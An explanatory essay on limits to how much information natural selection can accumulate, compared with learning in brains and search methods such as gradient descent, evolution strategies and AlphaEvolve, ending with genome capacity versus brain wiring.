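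Robert Worden reached a similar limit in 1995 by counting information in the phenotype (an organism's body and behaviour) rather than in its DNA. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, a postscript to the paper of the same name, Worden (2022) gives two examples of this measure. If half of one species has blue eyes and half brown, while all of another species has blue eyes, the second holds one more bit. Halving the spread of body weights in a species through selection also adds one bit. For a species with n offspring per couple, Worden's limit on the long-term gain is about log₂(n/2) bits per generation, the same limit found by counting survivors. All the traits under selection share this total. He concluded that a species can typically gain a few bits per generation, and any given part of the phenotype only a small fraction of a bit.

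Worden applied the limit to brains. Animals with complex brains have existed for over 500 million years, or about 100 million generations, he estimates. If brains gained a tenth of a bit in each generation, the design of any animal's brain contains at most about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. The human brain grew rapidly only in the last two million years, so he thinks humans share about 99% of their brain design with other primates and differ mainly in having more of the same circuits. He counts those two million years as 10,000 generations, which would make each generation 200 years long. With 25-year generations there would be 80,000, but a tenth of a bit in each still adds up to only 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte. If that is right, engineers who could match an ape's brain would need to find little more design information to match a human's.

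Worden admits that his mathematics is not rigorous, and he allows for short-term exceptions. For example, moles that had stopped developing eyes but kept the genes for them could regain their eyes within a few generations, and would appear to gain a lot of information very quickly. He expects any other complications he missed to change the result only slightly.

### MacKay's model and the effect of sex

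In 1999 the physicist David MacKay published a model in which selection works thousands of times faster than Kimura and Worden estimated. Each genome is a list of G bits, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good bits. In each generation the population doubles and then the less fit half dies. If mutation is the only source of variation, the population gains about one bit per generation, in line with the earlier estimates. If parents also mix their genes, it gains on the order of √G bits per generation.

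The square root comes from the spread of fitness in the population. With G random bits, individuals have G/2 good ones on average, with a standard deviation of √G/2. The better half of a bell curve lies on average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so killing the worse half raises the average by about 0.4√G good bits. Sex lets selection repeat this gain in the next generation, because each child gets a new mixture of its parents' genes, which restores most of the spread. Without sex, the survivors' children would be near copies of their parents, and the spread would soon shrink. For a genome of 10⁸ bits, the gain is about 4,000 good bits per generation.

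Worden objects that MacKay never defined the information his populations are supposed to gain. A bit is "good" only to someone who already knows which value is better, and the number of good bits is not a standard measure of information. In *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, the computer scientist Chris Watkins (2008) gives a better definition through a story about two geneticists. Alice is in prison, and her only way to send Bob a message is to breed fruit flies in her cell, choosing which ones reproduce. On an agreed day she releases them, and Bob catches one and reads its genome. The most information Alice can send this way is the most that selection can put into a genome. Bob may catch only one fly because every member of a species carries the instructions for building one.

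On this definition, if each of L positions in the genome has the favoured value with a probability p only slightly above one half, the genome holds about (2/ln 2) × L × (p − ½)² bits. In the first generation of MacKay's model, 4,000 extra good bits out of 10⁸ raise p from 0.5 to 0.50004, which could tell Bob less than half a bit. But the information grows with the square of p's distance from one half. If mating reshuffles the genes thoroughly in a large population, p reaches 0.504 after 100 generations. The genome then holds about 4,600 bits and gains about 90 more in each new generation. So Worden is right that good bits are not the same as information, but the information in MacKay's model still grows much faster than Worden's limit allows.

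Worden also objects to the model's assumption that fitness is additive, calling it absurd. A protein works only if it folds correctly, and its folding isn't a sum of separate contributions from its amino acids. In a chain of chemical reactions such as the Krebs cycle, which cells use to release energy, every enzyme has to work. Fitness then behaves more like a product than a sum, and if one factor is zero, so is the whole product.

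Selection can improve thousands of genes at once if each good gene multiplies fitness by a number slightly above one, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Selection has difficulty when one wrong part ruins everything, as it can in a protein.

Worden imagines a new organ, such as a detector of electric fields in a fish, that needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. Chance would produce all 40 bits together in only one fish in a trillion, so the organ has to evolve in stages, say ten of four bits each, with each stage adding 2% to fitness. With that advantage, a variant takes about 130 generations to spread from one fish in 16 to half the population. Ten stages therefore take 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. Worden can think of no way for sex to make a variant spread faster. But sex allows many variants to spread at the same time, because a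 fish can inherit one from its mother and another from its father. If all ten stages were useful independently, they could spread during the same 130 generations. Worden's rate is low because he assumes that each stage starts only after the previous one has spread. That may be true of a new sense organ, but many traits depend on many genes with small separate effects, and for those traits MacKay's assumption is much closer to the truth.

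### The 25-megabyte estimate

Selection also has to keep the information it has already stored, because copying errors damage it in every generation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, used this to estimate how much of a human genome can be meaningful. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, reasons as follows:

1. Mammals experience roughly one bit of selection per generation, as when two of a couple's four children survive to breed.
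2. When a mammal's cells copy DNA for the next generation, they make an error in about one base (a letter of the genetic code) in 10⁸.
3. Each harmful mutation eventually costs one death. A severe one kills its first carrier, while one that adds only 0.01% to the risk of dying may spread to 10,000 carriers before it kills one of them.
4. With 10⁸ meaningful bases, each child has one new harmful error on average. Since selection removes only one child for each that survives, it can't protect more bases than that.
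5. There are four kinds of base, so each holds two bits. The total is 2 × 10⁸ bits, or 25 megabytes.

He inferred that most of the genome's three billion bases must be junk. In the comments on the post, he added that the brain's core learning algorithms must also fit within 25 megabytes. That would be a small program by current standards. How much brain wiring a genome can specify is a separate question.

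Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check the argument, but the results did not confirm it. Each pair of parents had four children, and the better half of the population survived. Another participant, Wei Dai, rewrote the program to run faster and reported that the amount of information the population could keep grew as the inverse square of the mutation rate, rather than as the inverse, as Yudkowsky had expected. With one error per 10⁸ bases, this raises the limit from around 10⁸ bases to around 10¹⁶, over three million times the size of the human genome. Yudkowsky added a note to the post withdrawing his calculation, but not the older view that evolution has some limit of this kind.

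According to a later summary on the discussion site LessWrong, the error is in how the third step is used. Even if each mutation leads to one death, one death can remove many mutations, because the individuals who die tend to have more harmful mutations than average. If individuals carry M harmful mutations on average and mating is random, the number varies between individuals by about √M. If the half with the most harmful mutations dies, the average therefore falls by about √M in one generation. If G is the number of meaningful bases and μ is the error rate per base, each generation adds μG new harmful mutations per individual. In a genome where a fixed share of the bases are wrong, M is proportional to G, so selection can remove harmful mutations as fast as they arise as long as μG is no more than about √G, which holds for G up to about 1/μ².

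Watkins derived the same inverse-square law mathematically. To reach the limit, a species needs sex, a very long genome in which selection determines each position only weakly, and a population larger than about 1/(4μ), where μ is the error rate. For a mammal's error rate, that is 25 million. For a short genome that selection has to keep free of errors, he gets a limit of ln 2/μ, or about 69 million positions at the same rate. Yudkowsky's figure of 10⁸ bases is close to that, so it is roughly right for a species that stores its information in exact copies.

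Because the argument fails, it gives no reason to think that the human genome can't hold more than 25 megabytes, though the genome may still hold no more than that. Yudkowsky also pointed out that the Human Genome Project found only about 25,000 protein-coding genes, which would easily fit within his limit. But they would also fit within a much higher one, so they don't support his in particular.

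The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a different objection in the same discussion, arguing that Yudkowsky was using "information" in two senses. One is the number of choices that selection has made, each of which eliminates half the possibilities. The other is the number of bases that do something, which is what biologists mean when they ask how much of the genome is junk. Aaronson imagined a programmer who generates most of a program at random or by mechanical rules and may correct at most K bits by hand. In one sense, the finished program contains only K bits of meaningful information. But far more than K bits, perhaps every bit in the program, may matter to how it works, because the chosen bits interact with the rest in complicated ways.

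Yudkowsky accepted part of this. Evolution can copy an entire gene and then alter the copy, which produces a second working protein with far less selection than choosing every base would take, so he agreed that one bit per generation doesn't limit how many useful bases can change. But he maintained that copying errors threaten every base that matters, wherever it came from, so the 25-megabyte limit would stand. This answers Aaronson well, but it relies on a step that the simulations had refuted. Aaronson's distinction also matters for AI, because a few million bits of selection may have shaped a brain whose workings take far more than that to describe, and an engineer copying the brain might have to copy all of it.

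### Why weak selection stores more

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit, which explains much of the earlier disagreement. In any one generation,

ΔD ≤ k × N × ⟨C⟩

- D is the information in the population, in bits. It measures how much selection has changed the probabilities of the population's possible genetic states, compared with evolution by mutation and chance alone. ΔD is the gain in one generation.
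- N is the number of individuals.
- k is the number of parents per child that selection helps to choose. It is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual ones in which selection acts on both parents.
- C is the cost of selection, meaning the variation in reproductive success that selection uses. If a share x of the population has a certain genotype, and w is that genotype's fitness relative to the average, C is the sum of x × w × log₂ w over all genotypes. The brackets around C indicate an average over the states the population might be in.

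If everyone has the same prospects, every w is 1 and the cost is zero. If one eighth of the population does all the breeding, w is 8 for that eighth, and the cost is ⅛ × 8 × log₂ 8 = 3 bits. So the 3 bits in the example of the 16 children are the cost of selection. Kimura and Worden in effect took this cost as the most a population can gain. The proven ceiling is kN times higher, because producing the next generation requires kN choices of a parent, and the C bits of influence that selection has on each choice add up.

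A population gets close to the ceiling of N bits per unit of cost, where N is the population size, only when selection is weak. Suppose a useful variant appears in one member of an asexual population of 100. Without selection, it has a 1% chance of eventually taking over. Its success would be certain only if no other individual bred. This would store log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, and the cost would also be 6.6 bits, so the population would get one bit per unit of cost. Suppose instead that the variant raises fitness by only 0.1%. Its chance of taking over rises from 1% to about 1.1%, which stores only 0.00007 bits. But the cost is about a hundred times smaller than that, so the population gets about 100 bits per unit of cost, which is the ceiling for a population of this size.

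Most of the cost of strong selection comes from making the variant spread quickly, but once the variant has taken over, the genome contains no record of how fast it spread. Under weak selection, the variant spreads by chance, and selection only shifts the odds of the outcome. The earlier limits came from calculations that left out chance, so a variant could spread only if selection drove it the whole way.

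One weakly selected gene stores almost nothing, so this efficiency matters only if selection acts on many genes at once. Hledík and colleagues tested this by simulating a population of 40 individuals with 1,000 gene positions, each with a good and a bad version. Every good version raised fitness by 1%, the effects multiplied, and parents' genes were shuffled freely. Individuals started with about 500 good versions each. Once the population had settled, its genes held 88 bits of information, maintained by only 0.0012 bits of selection per generation. Each position contributed 0.088 bits, which means having the good version about 67% of the time instead of 50%. The population therefore held around 71,000 bits for each bit of selection per generation, whereas very strong selection would have held only about 1,400 at the same mutation rate.

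This simulation also helps answer one of Worden's arguments against MacKay. Worden pointed out that a fitness score from 0 to G provides at most about log₂ G bits of information about an organism, or 10 bits for 1,000 positions. The simulated population holds 88 bits because Hledík and colleagues, like Kimura, count how unlikely the result would be without selection, and a random genome would almost never have 670 good versions out of 1,000. But all 88 bits went into raising a single trait, so a population can gain a lot of information in this sense without acquiring a complicated design. A new protein or brain circuit may still evolve as slowly as Worden thinks.

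The simulation measured how much information selection can keep. Hledík and colleagues have no general limit for this, as they do for gains in information. They found that populations without sex keep less at any given cost, and that very strong selection works less well in a small population, because a good version of one gene may disappear along with bad versions of others. They think the amount of information most species keep is limited more by genome size or some other factor than by the cost of keeping it.

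### A ceiling for human evolution

The human and chimpanzee lineages separated about six million years ago, or 240,000 generations of 25 years. Suppose our ancestors numbered 10,000 (N), selection acted on both parents (k = 2), and the average cost of selection was 0.01 bits, which means the standard deviation in individuals' expected number of offspring was about 12% of the average. The ceiling is then 2 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 200 bits per generation, or 48 million bits (6 megabytes) over 240,000 generations. At one bit per generation, the total would be 240,000 bits, or 30 kilobytes.

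Both figures are upper limits, and the real gain could be far below either. To reach 6 megabytes, nearly all selection would have had to be weak, spread over a huge number of genes, and constant in direction for millions of years. Hledík and colleagues calculate similarly that a population of 10,000 could fill a tenth of the human genome with information in a million generations, but they add that this probably never happened. Some selection was surely strong, and changes in climate or disease can reverse its direction and undo earlier gains. Some selection also goes into preserving old information rather than adding more. The information gained also had to cover immunity, digestion and everything else besides the brain. If the brain's share was a tenth, as Worden supposed for illustration, it gained at most 600 kilobytes by the newer limit and 3 kilobytes by the older one.

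The limit also implies how many lives selection uses per bit retained. In a population of 10,000, it uses at least 50 lives per bit at 200 bits per generation, and 10,000 at one bit per generation. Engineers are unlikely to learn less per trial, but this comparison doesn't account for how useful each bit is.

### Bits of memory and bits of selection

A person takes in information far faster than natural selection does. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986) that adults hold about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes, in long-term memory and add roughly two bits per second while reading or looking at pictures. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that people think and act at about 10 bits per second, though their senses take in around 10⁹ bits per second. For instance, a fast typist strikes about ten keys a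 second, and each letter carries only about one bit because English is so predictable.

| What is counted | Bits | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Human lineage since chimpanzees, at 1 bit per generation | 2.4 × 10⁵ | 30 kilobytes |
| Worden's ceiling for the design of an animal brain | 10⁷ | 1.25 megabytes |
| Human lineage since chimpanzees, by the limit of Hledík and colleagues | 4.8 × 10⁷ | 6 megabytes |
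| Kimura's estimate for animals since the Cambrian | 10⁸ | 12.5 megabytes |
| Landauer's estimate of one adult's memory | 10⁹ | 125 megabytes |
| Thirty years at 10 bits per second | 10¹⁰ | 1.25 gigabytes |

By these figures, one adult remembers at least 20 times as much information as selection could have added to the whole human lineage in six million years. At the higher of the two rates, selection adds 0.02 bits per life. By Landauer's estimate, a reader stores that much in a hundredth of a second. But the two kinds of bits are not interchangeable, so this comparison does not show that learning has made selection's contribution negligible.

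The estimates measure different quantities. Bits of selection measure how unlikely a population's genes would be if chance alone had shaped them. Landauer's bits measure how much better people do on questions about something after they have experienced it. The figure of 10 bits per second is a rate of processing, and people forget most of what they process, so the bottom row of the table is not an amount of stored knowledge.

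A bit stored in the genes can also affect more than a bit learned during life. A remembered telephone number is about 33 bits and helps with one task, whereas 33 bits in the genes might adjust how neurons change with experience, and so affect everything a person learns. A child who inherits such bits is like the learner who knew part of the 20-bit string beforehand. The child can also pass them on to its own children, while a memory is lost when the person dies unless culture preserves it. But selection keeps only what affects reproduction, and much of what it has stored, such as defences against parasites, is no use to a learner.

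Landauer's way of measuring memory also leaves out inherited knowledge. In one of his methods, people who had read a passage filled in words missing from it, and he compared their answers with those of people who had not read it. He did not count whatever both groups could guess as information gained from reading. This is the right way to measure what reading adds, but it excludes everything the readers already had, including their language and whatever inherited structure had helped them learn it. A reader with better priors would guess more of the missing words without reading the passage, and so would appear to learn fewer bits from it.

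## Blind and directed search: theory and computer experiments

Natural selection stores so little per life partly because a life yields so little usable information. An animal leaves some number of offspring, and nothing records which of its genes helped. Someone training a neural network can usually learn much more from one trial by calculating how the result would have changed if each part of the network had been slightly different. Together, these calculated effects form the gradient, which is the main reason to expect engineers to search more efficiently than evolution did.

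### Gradient descent and evolution strategies

For a network with d weights, the gradient is a list of d numbers. Each number is the rate at which the network's error changes as one weight changes and the others stay fixed. Gradient descent calculates this list, changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats.

One way to get the list is to nudge each weight in turn, run the network again and divide the change in error by the size of the nudge. The formula in *Recent Theoretical Advances in Non-Convex Optimization* (2020) requires one extra run per weight, so a network with a million weights needs 1,000,001 runs. Backpropagation gets the same list from a single run. It keeps the output of each layer during the run, then works backwards from the error. A layer affects the error only through the layers after it, whose effects the algorithm has already worked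 out, so it never repeats a calculation. The backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the whole gradient takes about as much arithmetic as three runs, however many weights there are.

Backpropagation works only if every part of the system responds smoothly to small changes and the engineer knows how each part works. Often all that is available is a score, as when a robot falls over or stays up. Evolution strategies, which the engineer Ingo Rechenberg introduced in an early form in 1965, need nothing else. A simple modern version repeats these steps:

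1. Make N copies of the network and add a small random amount to every weight of each copy.
2. Run the copies and score them.
3. Convert each score into the number of standard deviations by which it is above or below the average.
4. Average the N sets of random changes, weighting each by its converted score, and add a small multiple α of the result to the original weights.

The original network therefore moves towards the copies that did well and away from those that did badly. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculate how accurate this movement is. Suppose the score rises steadily along the gradient and doesn't change at right angles to it. If a copy's random change has a component u along the gradient, its converted score is also u, so it contributes u² to the average, and u² averages 1. The network therefore moves a distance α along the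 gradient, whatever the number of copies. The rest of each random change doesn't affect the score, but averaging only partly cancels it out, leaving a sideways movement of α√((d − 1)/N).

With a million weights and 30 copies, the network moves about 183 units sideways for every unit in the right direction. That ratio falls to 10 with 10,000 copies and to 1 with a million copies, one for each weight.

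Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, proved that for convex problems, which have a single valley and no false bottoms, methods of this kind converge up to √d times more slowly than methods with gradients, where d is the number of weights, and that in general no method without gradients can do much better. For a million weights, the remaining error after a given number of steps can be 1,000 times as large. Since that error shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, matching the accuracy of a gradient method can take a million times as many steps. Their proof doesn't settle the case where scores are exact. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (2026) points out that an exact score may mix information about many weights, and that how much of the slowdown is unavoidable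 in that case is still partly an open question. Animals' lives don't produce exact scores, so this possible exception would not have helped natural selection.

### Thirty copies for billions of weights

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to fine-tune large language models of up to eight billion weights, with only 30 copies per step. The figures above had made the method look hopeless for models with billions of weights, and earlier projects had used populations of 10,000 or more on networks with at most a few million. The task was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. The team compared its results with those of PPO and GRPO, two standard methods of reinforcement learning, which lets a model attempt problems and makes successful attempts more likely.

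The evolution strategy did better on all seven models. On a Qwen model with three billion weights, it raised accuracy from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best reinforcement learning run reached 32.5%. Its average gain was 36.4 percentage points, against 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for the better version of GRPO. It usually needed less than a fifth as many practice attempts to match them. Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement learning settings separately for each model but used the same settings for every evolution strategy run, which should have favoured reinforcement learning.

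This result comes from one narrow task, in which gradient methods were not at their best. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model gets only one score for a whole answer. Backpropagation can calculate how to make the answer more likely, but not which words contributed to the score, so gradient methods also depend on random variation. If the training data contained worked solutions, the model could be corrected on every word, and an evolution strategy would probably lose its advantage.

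Dailey and colleagues explain why 30 copies can be enough. In a simple version of their model, the expected gain from one step is

α‖g‖ − α²T/(2N)

where ‖g‖ is the steepness of the slope and T is the total curvature, which measures how quickly the score falls as the weights wander off in all possible directions. Extra copies reduce only the second term. The gain is positive once N exceeds αT/(2‖g‖), and soon after that more copies hardly help. The number of weights matters only through T, so if most directions barely affect the score, a network can have billions of weights without needing more copies. A model with seven billion weights and 30 copies moves about 15,000 units sideways for each useful one, and it improves anyway. When Dailey and colleagues varied the population size on a 4×4 Sudoku task, the gain per step levelled off at around 30.

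They also found that for most of the training, all 30 copies did worse than the original, yet the original kept improving. The copies' relative scores still showed which directions were less bad, and averaging used this information to produce a small step that improved the original. Natural selection has no equivalent step, because each generation has to descend from actual variants. If those variants are all worse than their parents, the species gets worse.

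Even 30 copies may be more than necessary. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) improved results on two benchmarks with two copies, after they stopped converting scores into standard deviations. They conclude that small populations can fail because of how the method is implemented, but they don't claim that two copies are enough in general.

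Most of these successes start from a pretrained model. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested how much this matters by adding random changes to models and counting how often the changes helped. The share that helped rose steadily as the models grew from half a billion to 32 billion weights. They then tried an even blinder method, which makes thousands of random guesses around the pretrained weights, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers by vote. With the same amount of training computation, this mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies. However, the result takes 50 times as much computation to use afterwards, and part of the gain came from better formatting of answers rather than better reasoning.

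In a smaller experiment, Gan and Isola trained a simple network to continue curves of several kinds. Of 1,000 random changes to the trained network, some produced a good continuation of a particular straight line. Without pretraining, 1,000 random changes had almost no effect on the network's predictions. Random search works near pretrained weights because gradient descent on human-written text has already supplied most of the needed information, just as a learner who knows 15 bits of a 20-bit string can find the rest by guessing.

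Starting from random weights is harder, at least for language. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from scratch without backpropagation, using populations of up to 1,048,576 copies. On new text it needed 3.40 bits to predict each byte, against 3.58 for a model trained by backpropagation (lower is better). This is not a fair comparison of the methods, because the two models had different architectures and the baseline used the simplest form of gradient descent. Both models also predict poorly, given that English carries only about one bit per letter. Sarkar and colleagues report that pretraining, unlike fine-tuning, needed large populations. Recognising handwritten digits is a much easier task, and Dailey and colleagues trained a small network with 60,000 weights to do it from scratch with only 16 copies.

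### Limits on any learner

Gradient descent also depends on the prior that small changes to the weights have small and informative effects. David Wolpert and William Macready showed in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) that some such assumption is unavoidable. If every possible assignment of scores to designs is equally likely, the scores of the designs already tested give no information about the others, so all search methods that never test the same design twice perform equally well on average. A learner who is told how many of 20 bits are right needs at most 21 guesses, because similar strings have similar scores. If the scores were shuffled at random among the strings, the same method would do no better than guessing.

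These theorems don't prove that a machine can't learn quickly without evolution's knowledge, though people sometimes cite them as proof. They apply to evolution and brains as well, and the real world is not a random choice from all possible worlds. A learner has to start with some assumptions, but the theorems don't determine how many, or whether an engineer could write them down quickly.

Raj (2012), in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, makes a claim that would answer this. He holds that no efficient universal learner exists. To learn a set of skills efficiently, a learner must start with certain pieces of information about its environment, and it can acquire missing pieces only by blind trial and error or by luck. He estimates the cost of doing so with a simple model. Suppose the learner lacks C bits, and some improvement is always available by changing at most R bits. Each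 round then tries all 2ᴿ settings of R bits and keeps the best, and there are C/R rounds. Tests in the early rounds are shorter, because a half-finished learner has less to show, and this halves the total. The cost is therefore

½ × 2ᴿ × C/R

times the cost of a complete test.

For a human-like learner, Raj sets C at 400 million bits, based on estimates of the useful information in the human genome, and assumes that a complete test takes 25 years. With R = 30 and a billion learners tested in parallel, the search takes about 13 million rounds averaging 12.5 years each, or roughly 170 million years in total.

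Raj presents his principles as hypotheses, and the inputs to the estimate are uncertain. Each extra bit in R nearly doubles the total work, and nobody knows the right R for brains. To gain 30 bits in one round, selection would have to pick a single parent out of a billion, which is far more severe than anything animals undergo. He also admits that the smallest program able to learn like a person could differ greatly in size from the genome. More importantly, he considers only learners that get no help. An engineer can copy some of the missing bits from brains or human writing, and can use a gradient wherever there is one, which avoids trying all 2ᴿ settings. Raj's conclusion that AI systems could not rapidly build ever more capable successors therefore follows only if the remaining improvements have to come from blind trials.

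The computer scientist Leslie Valiant gave a more rigorous account of what blind trials can achieve in *Evolvability* (2009). In his model, an organism's genes encode a rule for responding to its surroundings. Each generation produces a limited number of mutants, and selection compares their rules by average performance over a limited number of experiences. A class of rules is evolvable if this process gets close to the best rule in a number of generations that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. Valiant proved that any evolvable class can be learned by a method that receives only averages over many examples. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman later showed that the evolvable classes are exactly those that can be learned by a method that receives only estimates of how closely each rule it proposes agrees with the right answers overall.

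A learner that sees only its overall performance misses patterns that a learner who sees individual examples can find. Suppose an animal has 20 sensors, each equally likely to be on or off, and the right response depends on whether an odd number of the sensors in some hidden subset are on. There are 2²⁰ possible subsets. Every wrong subset gives the right response exactly half the time, so overall performance doesn't show which wrong subsets are closer to the hidden one, and selection can do no better than random guessing. A learner who sees individual cases can treat each one as an equation and solve for the subset after about 22 cases on average.

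Valiant's result supports the idea that evolution is a weak kind of learning. But gradient descent has much the same trouble with this puzzle. A gradient helps only if it points toward a solution, and here the slope averaged over many examples is almost the same whichever subset is right. Since evolution did produce brains, the problems it solved can't all have been like this one.

### How variation comes to favour useful changes

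Evolution may also be less blind than usually described. Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argued in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016) that natural selection can learn from past environments which kinds of variation are worth producing. Genes regulate one another, and mutations can strengthen or weaken these regulatory connections. According to Watson's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?*, selection changes the connections in the direction that increases fitness, much as training changes a neural network's connections in the direction that increases reward.

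His example is an animal's legs. If the front and back legs vary independently, growing taller takes several separate mutations, and an animal with only some of them may be worse off than before. If earlier selection has linked the legs, one mutation lengthens them all, and a taller body can evolve step by step. The mutation is still blind in the biologist's sense, but it now produces a kind of change that worked before rather than a random change to the body.

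Engineers have a version of this too. The evolution strategies described above add an independent random amount to each weight, whereas an older variant called CMA-ES learns which weights to change together. CMA-ES must store a number for every pair of weights, about 10¹² for a million weights, so it is practical only for small networks.

This gives natural selection a prior, and it makes Turing's comparison between random mutation and an intelligent experimenter less one-sided. It is unclear how much this sped up the evolution of brains. Watson relies on computer models. Also, variation that fits past environments helps only if new ones resemble them. For example, an evolved link between front and back legs would hinder an animal that needed arms.

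### Lifetime learning as a guide

Learning within a lifetime can also direct selection. Hinton and Nowlan simulated a population of 1,000 organisms that had to find the one correct setting of 20 connections. At the start, half of the genes left their connections open to learning, a quarter fixed them correctly and a quarter fixed them wrongly. Each organism could try 1,000 random settings of its open connections. An organism that found the correct setting immediately was about 20 times as likely to become a parent as one that never found it, and this advantage fell steadily the later it succeeded.

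These rules let selection approach the correct settings gradually, because organisms that have more connections correctly fixed tend to succeed sooner and so leave more offspring. If genes fixed every connection at random, about one organism in a million would have them all right. With learning, roughly one in 1,800 can be expected to succeed in the first generation. The search still takes many trials. A thousand organisms with a thousand tries each can make a million tries in one generation, about as many as there are possible settings.

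Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, combined evolution with learning in neural networks. Each network inherited starting weights, then trained by backpropagation for 100 passes through the data to link items with their attributes, such as that a canary can fly. The three networks in each generation that did best after training became parents, but they passed on their starting weights with random noise added, not the weights they had learned. After 4,000 generations, networks needed 148 passes to master the task, compared with 1,597 for networks without evolved starting weights.

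The evolved networks were no better at the task before the full training. In a separate pole-balancing experiment, they kept the pole up for about five time steps on average, no longer than an untrained network. Networks produced by selection alone or by gradient descent alone reached the maximum of 1,000. Midler and Vazquez conclude that selection improved the networks' ability to learn rather than their performance.

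The journal eLife rated this evidence incomplete. One reviewer pointed out that the networks evolved and learned on the same task, so the result doesn't show that evolution made them better learners in general. The reviewer asked for a comparison in which networks get a little training and some noise but no selection. Another noted that the method closely resembles Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning with selection as the outer loop, and that others had already tried this. Passing every weight through the genes is also unrealistic, since a real genome is far too small to encode them all.

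Running the outer loop for 4,000 generations of 100 networks each took 40 million passes of training, and the result saves each later learner 1,449 passes. The outer loop therefore reduces total training only after about 28,000 learners have used its result. A species easily has that many descendants, and a company can copy one trained network as often as it likes.

### Informed proposals and new learning rules

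Without a gradient, a search can still be directed if something that understands the problem proposes the changes. Turing had an experimenter in mind for this role, and language models can now do part of the work. In *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) evolved system prompts, the instructions that a model reads before each task, while reinforcement learning adjusted the model's weights. Several prompts compete on the same problems. A language model then reads the attempts made with the winning prompt, writes down what went right and wrong, and edits the prompt accordingly. It also sometimes combines the strengths of several prompts into one.

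In one experiment, the model DeepSeek-v3.1 was trained on past problems from a mathematics competition and tested on a harder set. Reinforcement learning alone reached 38.8%, and adding evolved prompts raised this to 45.1%. The gains on two other mathematics tests were smaller, from 56.3% to 60.6% and from 50.0% to 52.7%. The combination also beat evolving the prompts without changing the model's weights. No baseline edited prompts at random, so the experiment doesn't measure how much better informed edits were than blind ones. However, random changes to English sentences would mostly produce nonsense.

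AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, does the same with computer programs. Language models suggest changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the models then suggest further changes based on the best programs. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969. It also made a routine used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their training time by 1%. In the team's own tests, removing the evolutionary loop or using only a smaller language model made the results worse, so both selection and the quality of the proposals mattered. AlphaEvolve is therefore good evidence that engineers can search faster than blind variation would. But because its proposals rely on what people have written about mathematics and programming, it is no evidence that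 engineers can do this without evolved brains.

A new learning algorithm is the most important thing a search could find for this debate, because it would be a better inner loop. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, used a machine to find one. They represented the learning rule as a neural network, which determined how agents playing 57 Atari video games updated their predictions and choices. The outer loop used backpropagation through the agents' learning to work out how to change the rule so that the agents would score more. The discovered rule outperformed the best rules that people had designed, including the one in DeepMind's MuZero, both on those games and on 16 others not used in the search. Finding it took about as much play as three ordinary experiments on the Atari games, far fewer than human researchers usually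 need.

In this case the search for a learning algorithm had a gradient to follow only because people had already decided what kinds of predictions an agent makes and how the rule acts on them, which left a set of adjustable numbers to tune. The gradient also covered only a short run of an agent's updates, so it favoured rules that help soon over rules that help late in training. Other kinds of change, such as a new architecture or a new way of storing memories, are often yes-or-no choices with no gradient. Testing one can take a whole training run, and an idea that fails in a small experiment may work in a large one.

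Directed search has a large and well-understood advantage over blind search where the gradient is informative. Its advantage is smaller and less well measured where a person or a model has to make educated guesses. If neither gradients nor educated guesses help with the remaining steps towards a learner like the brain, engineers would have to try designs more or less blindly, and Raj's exponential scaling would apply to them too.

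## What the genome can specify about the brain

The size of the genome limits how much of its brain's design an animal can inherit, which partly determines how much engineers would have to search for. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) compared the capacity of the human genome with the information needed to specify the brain's wiring. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 1,000 synapses (the junctions through which neurons pass signals to one another), or about 10¹⁴ synapses in total. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits (log₂ 10¹¹), so a list of where every synapse leads would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The human genome has about three billion bases at two bits each, so it can hold at most about 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes, and the list would need about 600,000 times that much.

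The list could be somewhat shorter. The order of a neuron's thousand targets doesn't matter, so ignoring it saves eight or nine bits per synapse. Many neurons also connect mainly to their neighbours, which saves more. But even at one bit per synapse, the list would be over 16,000 times too long. It also leaves out the strength of each synapse, and the genome has to specify the rest of the body too.

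A genome could hold a complete list of connections for a small enough brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table with a yes or no for every possible connection takes 302², or about 91,000 bits, while the worm's genome can hold about 200 million. Worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring. For the fruit fly, an intermediate case, *Unveiling and Steering Connectome Organization with Interpretable Latent Variables* (2025) puts the number of possible connections in the brain at 10¹⁰, so a full table would take about 30 times as many bits as the fly's 180 million bases can hold.

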